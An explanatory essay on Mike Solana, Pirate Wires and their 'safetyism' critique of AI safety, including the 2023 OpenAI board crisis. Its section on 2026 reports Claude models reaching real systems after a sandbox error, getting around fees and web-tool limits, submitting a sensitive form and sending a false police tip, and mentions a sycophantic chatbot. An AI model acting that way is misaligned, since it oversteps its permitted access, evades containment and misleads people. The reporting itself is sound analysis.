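# Mike Solana and Pirate Wires on AI Safety as "Safetyism"

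## Mike Solana, Pirate Wires and the word "safetyism"

Pirate Wires is an American publication about technology, politics and culture. Mike Solana, a writer who also works in venture capital, started it as a newsletter in 2020. Since 2022 he and his contributors have written often about artificial intelligence, and a good deal of that writing attacks the people who warn about it. Across several articles by different writers, they argue that much of the AI safety movement expresses a wider culture of fear, behaves like a sect, and gains power through institutional capture, which means taking control of the work of a company, agency or legislature and using it for the movement's own ends. The critics call the underlying attitude "safetyism", which means treating safety as a value that overrides all others, including growth, freedom and discovery.

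"AI safety" has two senses in these arguments. Researchers mostly mean work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, such as help with weapons or the loss of human control over very capable machines. Critics also use the term for rules about what a chatbot may say or draw. Someone can object to those rules and still want the work on serious harm done. Pirate Wires has published complaints about both.

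### Solana and his publication

Solana studied English at Boston University and went into book publishing. He edited non-fiction at the Penguin Group, including bestsellers on technology, politics, philosophy and humor, according to *Mike Solana*, a biography from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology-policy think tank. In 2014 he published a book, *Citizen Sim*, and wrote an opinion piece for Wired headlined "Stop Writing Dystopian Sci-Fi—It's Making Us All Fear Technology". His interest in fear of technology therefore predates the present AI boom by most of a decade.

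He went from Penguin to Founders Fund, the venture capital firm that Peter Thiel started in 2005 with Ken Howery and Luke Nosek. Older biographies list him as a vice president, but the firm's staff page, *Michael Solana*, gives his title as chief marketing officer as of August 2026. He also runs the firm's podcast, its annual summit and Hereticon, which the firm bills as "a conference for thoughtcrime". The theme of the October 2024 Hereticon was "Apocalypse Ball", and the invitation included a joke that guests who were not trying to destroy the world might not be trying hard enough. He remains editor-in-chief of Pirate Wires, which covers the industry in which Founders Fund invests.

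In the note that launched the Pirate Wires website, Solana wrote that he started the newsletter in the summer of 2020, during the pandemic, when he was at home in San Francisco reading press coverage of the city's unrest and disagreeing with nearly all of it. As its readership grew, he hired writers and editors and expanded to four newsletters, on subjects from business and science to local politics. He then moved them from Substack, a newsletter platform in which he is an investor, to their own site behind a paywall. Pirate Wires now has more than 100,000 subscribers. Christopher Beam, who profiled Solana for The Atlantic in 2024, called it a must-read among Silicon Valley's "anti-woke crowd". Politico has called it libertarian-leaning, The Guardian conservative, and UnHerd "MAGA-adjacent". Trae Stephens, a partner at Founders Fund, has said that reading it is like being inside Solana's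 brain.

Solana is combative and likes to joke. The opening of Beam's profile, which survives in RealClearBooks' *The Most Opinionated Man in America* (2024), lists his opinions, among them that building things is good, that the media are unfair to tech companies, that "misinformation" is an excuse to stifle speech and that the moon should be a state. The list also includes the view that the Capitol rioters of January 6 should have been shot, which he later took back. This style makes his claims about AI hard to test, because a sentence in Pirate Wires may be a factual allegation, an exaggeration for effect or a joke, and a single paragraph sometimes contains all three.

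AI safety is only one of the publication's targets. Zoë Bernard's account of pro-tech media for Business Insider, excerpted in Longreads' *Inside the Broletariat Revolution* (2024), names others: the public health official Anthony Fauci, diversity programs (especially Google's), Disney, and Katherine Maher, the head of NPR. The complaint about Fauci is that he presided over a collapse of trust in institutions, and the one about Google is that its diversity culture spoiled its products. The charge that AI safety advocates capture institutions resembles both. This resemblance doesn't make the charge false, but it is a reason to check the facts of each case separately.

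### What Founders Fund owns

Solana accuses other people of conflicts of interest, so the large AI investments of his employer, Founders Fund, matter. The Information reported in 2026 that the firm had spent a $4.6 billion fund, raised the year before, on seven startups, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cognition. Its average investment was $600 million. The firm then asked its investors for another $6 billion, the first time in two decades that it had returned to them within two years. An earlier report in The Information, on the firm's annual meeting, listed OpenAI, the data center builder Crusoe and the nuclear fuel startup General Matter among its biggest AI investments, and described the strategy as a turn away from caution. Founders Fund had earlier invested in DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory.

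Most of this money went in after Pirate Wires had published its best-known pieces on AI. But the Wall Street Journal reported in January 2023 that Founders Fund was in talks to buy OpenAI shares. Ten months later, on November 22, Pirate Wires (2023) published a long essay by Solana on the firing of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In it he alleges that members of OpenAI's board had conflicts of interest, but he never mentions Founders Fund. The size of any stake the firm held then is unclear. A disclosure would have taken one sentence. Pirate Wires included one in a December 2024 story about the betting company Polymarket, telling readers that Polymarket was an advertiser.

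It is less clear how far the money explains the opinions. Founders Fund and Thiel reportedly paid for the newsletter in its early days, while Solana maintains that the company is fully independent. The firm's investments also give it conflicting interests. Founders Fund now profits if Anthropic does well, yet Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI partly over safety, is the leading laboratory with the closest ties to the movement that Pirate Wires attacks. The firm's AI companies do share an interest in building quickly under light regulation. That is a fair reason to read the publication's articles on AI law with some suspicion, but not to ignore their arguments.

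### The people and the labels

Solana's opponents belong mainly to two groups that share many members. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the best ways to do good. It began largely with global poverty and later became a large funder of AI safety work. The rationalists are the community around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings on reasoning and AI risk. Many AI safety researchers belong to neither group, and an argument about the habits of either group does not automatically apply to them.

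Both circles worry about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. With AI, the worry usually concerns alignment, the task of making a system pursue what its makers or users intend. A capable system that pursued something slightly different might be very hard to stop. The standard example is a machine that sets out to make paperclips and uses up the world, including people, to do so. In *Chaos (A Future History of Artificial Intelligence)*, Solana tells the paperclip story for laughs, then gives "alignment" his own meaning. He wants to align the values of "the men who control the robots and the rest of us". This is a question of political power that would remain even if a machine obeyed its owners perfectly.

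The remaining words are mostly insults. A "doomer" thinks advanced AI is likely to cause catastrophe. A "decel", short for decelerationist, wants AI development slowed. Writers often treat the two as the same, but a person can want a slowdown to protect jobs or artists without expecting anyone to die, or expect disaster and think a slowdown is hopeless. An accelerationist wants technology, especially AI, developed as fast as possible, and many use the name proudly. The OpenAI essay opens with the epigraph "it is not enough to be non-decel, we must be anti-decel", which parodies a well-known anti-racist slogan, mocking another of the publication's targets while urging readers to oppose decels.

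"I'm not a blind accelerationist," Solana wrote in April 2023, adding that concern about AI is generally justified.

### Where "safetyism" comes from

*The Coddling of the American Mind* (2018), by Greg Lukianoff, who runs a free-speech organization, and Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist, popularized the word "safetyism". The book is about American childhood and university life. It defines safetyism as a culture or belief system in which safety has become "a sacred value", so people won't trade it off against other practical and moral concerns, however unlikely or trivial the danger.

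Lukianoff and Haidt make two further claims in their book. One is that "safety" had come to include emotional safety, so that a visiting speaker with offensive views could count as a danger to students. The other is that this kind of protection backfires. They argue that children are antifragile, a term they take from the essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb for things that grow stronger under stress. They compare the mind with the immune system, noting that children whose parents kept them away from peanuts in infancy were more likely to develop peanut allergies than children who ate peanuts early. Lukianoff and Haidt were troubled by the spread of the vocabulary of safety from injuries to feelings, but they had no complaint about car seats or childproofed homes and counted the fall in child deaths as a success.

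Applied to AI, the word shifts back from feelings to physical and technical hazards. Byrne Hobart, who writes the finance and technology newsletter The Diff, and Tobias Huber, a writer and tech founder, used it this way in *Against Safetyism*, their 2023 essay for Pirate Wires. Near the start, in a passage RealClearBooks reprints under the same title, they object to the engineering assumptions that nobody can build safety measures into advanced AI and that nobody can contain it. In their 2024 book *Boom*, they write that "AI safetyism" has become dominant in Silicon Valley, and that the obsession with alignment could hold back progress so far as to "become an existential risk in itself" (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2025). On this view safetyism could harm everyone, not only overprotected students, by delaying or preventing inventions.

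Some of the word's original meaning still applies to AI. The charge of safetyism fits any group that refuses to weigh safety against anything else, whatever the hazard, and one can check this by looking at what the group proposes. A rule that a company must test a model before selling it is a trade-off on its face. An indefinite worldwide halt comes closer to treating safety as a sacred value, though even people who want a halt may have reached that position by weighing the trade-offs and judging disaster very likely.

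The rest fits less well. Antifragility has a partial counterpart in engineering, since aviation became safe largely because investigators learned from crashes, and banning every small failure would have stopped that learning. But someone has to be left to learn from a failure, and an existential catastrophe is by definition not a small one. The phrase about unlikely or trivial danger is also harder to apply to AI. Most people can form a view of how much harm a campus lecture will do, but the size of the danger from advanced AI is in dispute, so a critic who calls a precaution "safetyism" because the danger is trivial has assumed the conclusion. The critic must separately show that the danger is small, or that the precaution's harms outweigh its benefits.

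### Who wrote what

Hobart and Huber (2023) wrote *Against Safetyism*, the text most people would cite as Solana's statement on the subject. Solana contributed only a one-paragraph preface endorsing it with reservations, in which he calls work in the field "as dangerous as it is important" and complains that the AI safety people are "a little bit out of control". He adds that the philosophy of safetyism is "perhaps" more dangerous than any of the field's existential concerns.

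His own articles vary more than the slogan suggests. In *Demonic*, an essay on image generators that Pirate Wires ran in September 2022, he asked whether artists were being robbed and ended by advising "some caution". *Chaos* followed in early 2023, and the essay on Altman's firing came that November. In *Google's Culture of Fear*, he reported on the company's internal politics after the public failure of its Gemini model, focusing far more on content rules than on catastrophe. His colleagues Sanjana Friedman and Brandon Gorrell wrote the articles against SB 1047, a California bill, vetoed by the governor in September 2024, on safety duties for developers of the largest AI models.

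| Text | Author | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Demonic* | Solana, in Pirate Wires | September 21, 2022 | Image generators and the future of creative work |
| *Chaos* | Solana | Early 2023 | Disruption from AI, and who controls it |
| *Against Safetyism* | Hobart and Huber, with a preface by Solana | April 17, 2023 | Fear of AI as a brake on progress |
| Essay on OpenAI | Solana, in Pirate Wires | November 22, 2023 | The firing of Sam Altman and the role of EA |
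| *Google's Culture of Fear* | Solana | Early 2024 | Google's diversity policies and the Gemini failure |
| Articles on SB 1047 | Friedman and Gorrell | July 2024 | The California bill and its backers |

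## The argument that AI caution is a form of cultural fear

*Against Safetyism*, by Hobart and Huber, argues that AI doomsday scenarios rest on weak assumptions and that the same kind of fear has already held back nuclear power and other technologies. Because delay also harms people, they argue, a society that gives in to this fear for long enough could cause a catastrophe of its own. Solana endorsed the essay, but his own writing on AI is gloomier and harder to categorize.

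### The doomsday assumptions

In the opening that RealClearBooks reprints, Hobart and Huber discuss the thought experiments of the paperclip machine and Roko's basilisk, a future AI that punishes everyone who knew it might exist and didn't help build it. They object that such stories rest on many assumptions, including that natural selection would shape an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly human ability across most tasks) and that a superintelligent machine would "invariably turn evil". They call these assumptions questionable and often anthropomorphizing, meaning that people picture the machine as a kind of human.

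That is a fair description of the basilisk, which behaves like a vengeful king, and of many films. It doesn't fit the paperclip machine, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous to show that a system could be lethal without malice or ambition. Later scenarios follow the same pattern. In one ending of "AI 2027", a forecast from the AI Futures Project, an AI covers the land with factories and solar panels and then kills nearly everyone because people are in the way. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), the psychologist Steven Pinker finds this absurd, but the AI's motive is closer to that of a developer clearing a site than to a villain's.

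People can also worry about AI without believing it will "invariably" end in disaster. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote "AI 2027", has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Most people in alignment research agree with Hobart and Huber that engineers could in principle build safety measures into advanced AI, since the research would otherwise have no point, but they doubt that companies will do it in time.

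### From nuclear power to existential risk

The wider theory comes from Hobart and Huber's book *Boom*, published by Stripe Press. *Boom* contrasts the decades before the 1970s, when transformative inventions came quickly, with the stagnation since. From cases such as the Manhattan Project, the Apollo program and Bitcoin, Hobart and Huber conclude that great advances grow out of the same dynamics as financial bubbles. People commit to a future with more confidence than the evidence warrants, which draws in the money and talent that can make it real. On this theory, caution does harm that an ordinary review of a single project would miss, because it weakens the shared enthusiasm that other projects depend on.

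They also think the culture has changed. Part of the evidence in Reason's interview *Byrne Hobart* (2024) is a rise in words of caution, worry and risk in contemporary literature. Word counts like these don't show whether a society has become more fearful or has learned about more dangers. For example, people wrote little about the risks of asbestos before doctors connected it with cancer.

*Boom* puts AI first in a list of such fears. In a passage quoted by Cafe Hayek, Hobart and Huber complain of "pseudo-environmental" policy against nuclear energy, a backlash against fracking that counts some carbon dioxide and ignores the rest, and critics who call space exploration an escape from problems on Earth. Nuclear power is the best of these examples. It kills far fewer people per unit of electricity than coal does, and where countries cancelled or closed reactors, coal often replaced part of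 the lost power. The people who died from the smoke don't appear in any list of nuclear accidents. If slower AI research delayed a medicine by five years, the people who died waiting for it would be overlooked in the same way.

The deaths caused by delaying AI can be roughly weighed against the risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of more than 8 billion. Suppose advanced AI would prevent 10 million of those deaths a year, so that a one-year pause would lose 10 million lives. Counting only people alive now, the pause would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 10 million divided by 8 billion, or about an eighth of a percentage point. If AI would prevent every death, the pause would have to lower the chance by about three-quarters of a point. By this calculation, someone who puts the chance of extinction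 at one in a million should reject the pause, while someone who puts it at one in five and thinks a year of research would lower it by one percentage point should accept it. They may care equally about the victims of delay, but they disagree about how large the danger is and whether a pause would reduce it.

Caution about AI could be an existential risk only if the loss it caused were permanent. A decade's delay wouldn't qualify unless it left humanity exposed to another threat, such as an engineered pandemic that better technology would have stopped, or unless the restrictions could never be lifted. Some writing on existential risk has considered permanent restrictions, though they sound far-fetched.

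### Solana's own worries

*Demonic*, his 2022 essay for Pirate Wires, is mostly about artists. Solana likes the idea that comic writers who can't draw will get illustrators, that viewers will get a 27th season of a favorite show, and that a model trained on all his old columns will do in an hour what used to take him ten or twelve. Then he asks what happens when creative work is unlimited and its price falls toward zero. He argues that talented people won't enter a field where a machine does adequate work for a thousandth of the cost. Machines will keep recycling what people made when they were still paid to make new things, and culture will stop changing, like the simulated world of *The Matrix*, which replays 1999 forever. His caution is meant to protect novelty, which is roughly what Hobart and Huber want to protect.

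In *Chaos*, published a few months later, Solana extends his complaint about humanizing machines to the optimists. He argues that *Ex Machina*, with its killer robot, and *Her*, with its lovable one, share a flaw because both are concerned only with whether the machine will be nice or mean. He expects machines to take over much legal, clerical and creative work, guided by a very small number of programmers. The programmers' political choices would reach everyone through AI teachers, doctors and moderators that seem impartial. He calls AI "a centralizing technology" and faults the "techno optimists" for failing to describe a future anyone would want.

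In *Chaos*, he sets extinction aside mainly because of timing. He wrote that the AI of early 2023 was nowhere near capable enough, and that even the most pessimistic forecasters thought extinction was some way off. He joked that "at least five years or so" remained, which would be until early 2028 at the soonest. If AI's weakness is the reason that the only alignment that matters is between its owners and everyone else, that conclusion becomes less convincing as AI improves.

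Solana's preface to Hobart and Huber's essay has narrower targets than the essay. He dismisses complaints about chatbots that break up marriages and about "racist computers", and says that firebombing data centers is no reasonable alternative to progress. The marriage complaint refers to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had urged a New York Times columnist to leave his wife. The firebombing line seems to refer to Yudkowsky's argument in Time that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike to enforce an international ban. Solana's objections do not address the technical argument that a capable system might pursue the wrong goal.

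Solana had felt his first genuine concern about AI risk by May 2025, according to an interview summary in TBPN Digest's *Mike Solana on DC culture shock, the Ezra Klein 'abundance' rebrand* (2025). He had seen a model confirm the delusions of grandeur of a user who seemed mentally ill. The summary contrasts this with misalignment, but flattery of this kind is a plain case of it. That same week, OpenAI had withdrawn a ChatGPT update for flattering users too much. The company had wanted a helpful assistant, but it later traced part of the problem to training that rewarded replies users liked.

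In the same interview he dismissed most AI forecasts as noise, because forecasters have so much to gain from strong claims. He has a point, but it also applies to confident reassurance, and if nobody can forecast AI, nobody can rule out bad outcomes.

### Whether AI is another nuclear power

Nuclear history is less one-sided than the passage in *Boom* suggests. One commenter at Roots of Progress, a newsletter on the history of technology, rejected the choice between safetyism and anti-safetyism and pointed out that much nuclear safety work was very good. When part of the reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, the containment building kept nearly all the radioactive material inside. Chernobyl's reactor had no such building. More accidents like Chernobyl would probably have left the world with less nuclear power, so some of the caution helped the industry grow.

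Nuclear weapons are an example of too little caution. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) opens with Castle Bravo, the American thermonuclear test of 1954. Its designers, who were among the best physicists in the world, expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15 because they had treated one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel as nearly inert. The fallout caused deaths, though the number is still disputed, and exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. Hobart and Huber count the Manhattan Project, which led to that bomb, among their model breakthroughs.

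Anyone can pick a precedent that suits their argument, so the comparison between AI and nuclear power has to rest on features the two share. Extra caution about reactors did more harm than good largely because the worst accident at a plant harms a region, and the survivors can study it. Engineers also understood fission well enough to calculate much of what a reactor would do. If advanced AI resembles reactors in both respects, Hobart and Huber's comparison holds. People who fear advanced AI think its worst accident might leave nobody to learn from it, and they note that developers can't predict in detail how the models they train will behave.

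Several prominent people who worry about AI lack the unease about nuclear plants and new drugs that would be expected if their worry came from a cultural dread of technology in general. In 2023 Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who regards extinction from AI as a real risk, described an imaginary dial of progress that sets how freely a society lets people build and invent. He would turn it all the way up, AI included, but he would much prefer separate dials, so that people could build more houses and solar panels while holding back on chemical weapons and a few other things. He argued that a richer and more hopeful society would feel less pressure to bet everything on AI.

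Mowshowitz meant the dial mainly to explain his opponents. He suspected that the economist Tyler Cowen and the investor Marc Andreessen think public debate can only push progress as a whole up or down, and that any warning about AI, even a sound one, therefore pushes it down. The list in *Boom* fits this view, placing AI next to fracking and space travel as though one attitude governed them all. If Mowshowitz is right about his opponents' motives, some attacks on AI safety have little to do with whether AI is dangerous. He granted that the single dial is partly real, and he proposed a trade in which people worried about AI would campaign harder for housing and energy while their opponents left room for narrow measures against extinction.

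*We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (Toner 2025) accepts more of the complaint. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who sat on the OpenAI board that fired Altman, says the "safetyist" label doesn't fit the people she knows. They adopt technology early, and their ties to EA have made them fond of bets with a small chance of a huge payoff. But she thinks another charge is fair, one she takes from Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies*, which contrasts dynamism, a world of constant discovery and competition, with stasis, a world regulated and engineered for stability.

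Toner finds several AI safety ideas "quite stasist". Her least favorite is Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black ball, representing a technology that destroys civilization. Bostrom concludes that general protection against such technologies would require real-time surveillance of the whole world. Toner also lists the long-unquestioned assumption that having fewer leading AI projects, perhaps ideally only one, would be safer, and a brief push in 2023 to require developers to get licenses before training the most powerful models. She helped run two workshops on licensing that August and concluded that it wasn't feasible at the time.

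Hobart and Huber's claim about existential risk does apply here, because worldwide surveillance with no end date is a restraint that people might never be able to remove. A single AI project would also give a few people the power over everyone else that Solana feared in *Chaos*. According to Toner, people in AI safety have begun to count concentrated power among the existential risks. But she adds that AI could end dynamism too, since a world in which people are dead or powerless isn't dynamic, however active its machines are. She sees promise in company transparency, whistleblower protection and independent audits, which are forms of caution that don't put anyone in charge of the future.

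### What the source of a fear can show

Even if an anxious culture produces much of the worry about AI, the worry could still be right, just as a hypochondriac can have cancer. Finding out requires examining the evidence about AI itself.

The source of a belief affects how much an outsider should learn from other people holding it. Imagine a society that raises the alarm over 90 percent of harmless technologies and 95 percent of dangerous ones. An observer who gives a new technology a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and then hears the alarm, should raise that estimate only to about 10.5 percent. If the society raised the alarm over just 10 percent of harmless technologies, the same observer should raise it to about 51 percent. So a critic who shows that people panic about everything has a good reason to ignore the panic, but has given no reason to go below 10 percent and has not addressed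 the worried people's arguments and experiments.

So it matters that Mowshowitz likes most technology, and it also matters who else is worried. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half thought there was at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control, and 72 percent wanted society to give safety research more priority. People who chose AI as a career are unlikely to fear technology in general. Still, being good at building models doesn't make someone good at forecasting, and Solana's remark about noise applies to these numbers too.

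Looking at how people handle inconvenient evidence is a more useful way to check for bias. A fearful group would dismiss reassuring results and never consider the drawbacks of delay, while investors who gain from faster AI development are tempted to dismiss AI incidents.

### The record of 2026

Hobart and Huber were right to call the doomsday scenarios hypothetical in April 2023. The catastrophes remain hypothetical, but AI systems have since shown some of the behavior those scenarios describe.

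Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real computer systems. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had left it online. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. The search missed a batch, and Anthropic didn't find the fourth case, from January, until August. A later scan of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. Because Claude had been led to expect a simulation, the incidents are weak evidence about what it would do knowingly. They are better evidence about containment, which failed here because someone set up a test badly. *Against Safetyism* says doomsayers wrongly assume that containment is impossible.

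The October cases are milder and closer to what alignment researchers had warned about. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around a token or fee that guarded data, used link shorteners to evade limits on its web tool, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) adds that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, saying it had seen someone who matched the description.

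Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It then stopped giving Claude live web access in internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). The precaution took little effort, was easy to reverse, and followed a small failure, the kind aviation also learned from.

A false tip to the police is not a step toward extinction, but a machine that goes around an obstacle without malice is the core of the paperclip story. Pinker distinguishes AI safety from AI doom, and a skeptic who draws that line can accept this point and support work on such failures while thinking that forecasts of human extinction are fantasy.

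*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. The review comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They found Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. They call their review relatively lightweight because they saw only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. METR is part of the AI safety community that Pirate Wires distrusts, but a group that wanted to spread fear would be unlikely to agree that the risk was low.

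Solana gave much the same reason for calm in early 2023, when he wrote that AI was not advanced enough to end the world. That is a good reason as long as it remains true. In November, after Anthropic had given it far more access, METR reassessed the July models in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), this time for the danger from AI that speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

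## The "cult" charge: effective altruism and the firing of Sam Altman

Hobart and Huber blamed a whole culture for the fear of AI. Seven months later, in *OpenAI, the Complete Story*, Solana focused on a much smaller group, writing that a sect of effective altruists and rationalists had taken over OpenAI's board and nearly destroyed the company. He published the essay on November 22, 2023, when few outsiders knew why the board had fired Altman. Since then, a law firm has investigated and several of the people involved have testified under oath, so each step of his explanation can now be compared with the firm's findings and the testimony.

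### Five days in November

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit because its founders didn't want a single for-profit company to control superintelligence, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, written during the crisis. By 2019 the work had become too expensive for a charity, so OpenAI set up a for-profit company that could take investors' money but remained under the control of the nonprofit's board. The directors had a duty to make sure that advanced AI benefited humanity, even if investors lost money, and they could halt the company's work on AGI.

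By November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The outside directors were Toner, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, a founder of the question-and-answer site Quora.

On Friday, November 17, the board fired Altman, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It also removed Brockman as a director, and he quit the company. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took over until Sunday, when the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. By Monday Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, had said it would hire Altman and Brockman, more than 95 percent of OpenAI's staff had threatened to leave, and Sutskever had apologized. On Tuesday the board agreed to rehire Altman. Of the four directors who had voted him out,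 only D'Angelo kept his seat.

### Solana's explanation

Solana starts with the fact that three of the board's nine directors had left earlier that year and the rest couldn't agree on replacements. None of the remaining directors held equity in the company, he writes, so they had nothing to lose if it failed. He argues that without money at stake, "status dictates everything", and that these directors wanted status only from other effective altruists. He calls that circle "a kind of doomsday cult" that worships an evil AI god, with Yudkowsky as its pope. In his account, the directors tried to cripple the company to please the cult and save the world from its god.

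He also accuses three directors of conflicts of interest. D'Angelo had created a product that competed with OpenAI's. Toner and McCauley had ties to Open Philanthropy, a large EA funder financed by Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who had also invested in Anthropic. These accusations fit badly with the rest of the argument. Solana's claim that the directors were seeking status depends on their having no economic motive, and a competing business is an economic motive.

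### Who wanted Altman gone

Solana was right that the empty board seats mattered, but the person waiting for the chance to replace Altman was OpenAI's own chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Sutskever gave evidence in October 2025 in a lawsuit against the company by Elon Musk, another OpenAI founder. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year but thought it unfeasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The board departures created that majority.

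The EA ties were real too. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, McCauley sat on the British board of an organization that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, and both advised a research center on AI governance. But they had only two of the board's six votes, and a majority required four. Solana says almost all the directors were under the cult's control or heavy influence, yet he offers nothing connecting D'Angelo to EA and elsewhere calls him "arguably sane". He asks whether the others had won Sutskever over by using the language of EA.

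The testimony suggests otherwise. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Toner told the court the process began when Sutskever came to her with his concerns. Sutskever said he had dealt with Toner and McCauley only infrequently in 2023. He thought it was most likely D'Angelo who asked him to put his complaints in writing. Sutskever also owned a stake in OpenAI, contrary to Solana's statement that no director did, and said he hadn't worried about losing it.

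Even for the outside directors, having no equity is weak evidence that they acted for status. OpenAI's founders chose a nonprofit so that profit wouldn't sway decisions. Judges have no stake in their cases either, and nobody concludes from this that they must be ruling to impress their friends. If the directors had wanted admiration from people who fear AI, they could have announced that they had fired Altman to protect the world, but they didn't. Shear, whom Solana describes as a committed AI doomer, said publicly that the board's reasons were completely different from any specific disagreement on safety.

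Solana's evidence for a chain of command consists mostly of Yudkowsky's posts. Yudkowsky commented on the firing as though his opinion mattered, and later denied having influence over the board. Solana finds the denial suspicious because nobody had asked for it. By that reasoning, it is hard to name anything Yudkowsky could have said that would count against the charge.

Solana uses the word "cult" because he thinks small, insular groups with their own culture all fall into the same irrational psychology. He has a point about the insularity. In the deposition, Sutskever confirmed that Holden Karnofsky, long a leader of Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic, whose brother Dario runs the company. But plenty of startups and investment firms are also small and insular and have couples among their staff. A doomsday cult usually also has a leader whom members obey and a prophecy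 they believe regardless of the evidence. Solana shows neither at OpenAI, where one of the supposed converts changed sides within three days.

### The complaint about candor

Solana joked that the board's stated reason amounted to Altman being "a bad texter". He relied on a message to staff from Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, who ruled out malfeasance and blamed a breakdown in communication. Solana concluded that the hint of wrongdoing was an invention, an exaggeration or a misunderstanding. His impatience is understandable, since the board had refused to give details.

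The law firm WilmerHale then investigated for three months, reading more than 30,000 documents and conducting dozens of interviews. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the board's public statement had accurately given its reasons, and that the board had fired Altman because it no longer trusted him, not because of product safety, finances or the pace of development. It also found that the board had moved too fast, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

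This weakens both halves of Solana's account, since the directors meant what they said about candor and weren't trying to stop a dangerous machine. But OpenAI had already rehired Altman and had a strong reason to tell customers that safety wasn't the issue. Shear had no such reason, and he had said much the same in November. WilmerHale's finding is also limited to what the directors believed, and doesn't establish that Altman lied to them.

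In October 2023 Toner co-wrote an academic paper that compared OpenAI unfavorably with Anthropic. In December, The New Yorker reported that Altman had approached other directors one at a time about replacing her, and that some of them felt, after comparing notes, that he had misrepresented their views to each other. A person who knew Altman's side told the magazine that he had been "ham-fisted" but hadn't tried to manipulate anyone. On a podcast in May 2024, Toner said that Altman had lied to other directors to push her out, had not told the board he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. A director might reasonably be angry about inaccurate safety information without thinking that any existing product was dangerous.

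She repeated part of this in testimony for the trial of Musk's suit in spring 2026. Robertson and Lopatto (2026), reporting from the trial for The Verge, write that she learned of ChatGPT's existence from screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. Murati testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Solana had portrayed Murati as Altman's loyal ally, and she did try to bring him back. But Sutskever's deposition shows that she had also supplied most or all of the screenshots in the 52-page memo he wrote for the outside directors. On the first page, he accuses Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying".

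The memo drew so heavily on Murati that it and her testimony aren't independent sources. Sutskever admitted that he hadn't checked her claims with other people named in the memo, because it hadn't occurred to him. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Toner's complaints rest partly on her own dealings with Altman. In a statement in Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman* (2024), she and McCauley said they had told WilmerHale's investigators of "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight".

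Altman denied it under oath, blaming misunderstandings and saying, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The court never settled the question, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not consider the merits, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. Three senior colleagues, two of them with no known tie to EA, have made much the same complaint under oath, so "bad texter" no longer describes it adequately. Altman may still have a better answer to some of these charges than his critics allow.

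### What Solana got right

He called the firing one of the great disasters in the history of corporate governance, and hardly anyone disagrees. Sutskever testified that the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced. He hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way. WilmerHale found that the directors believed they were fixing a management problem and didn't foresee that they would destabilize the company. That is a serious failure of judgment, but it is different from the sabotage Solana describes.

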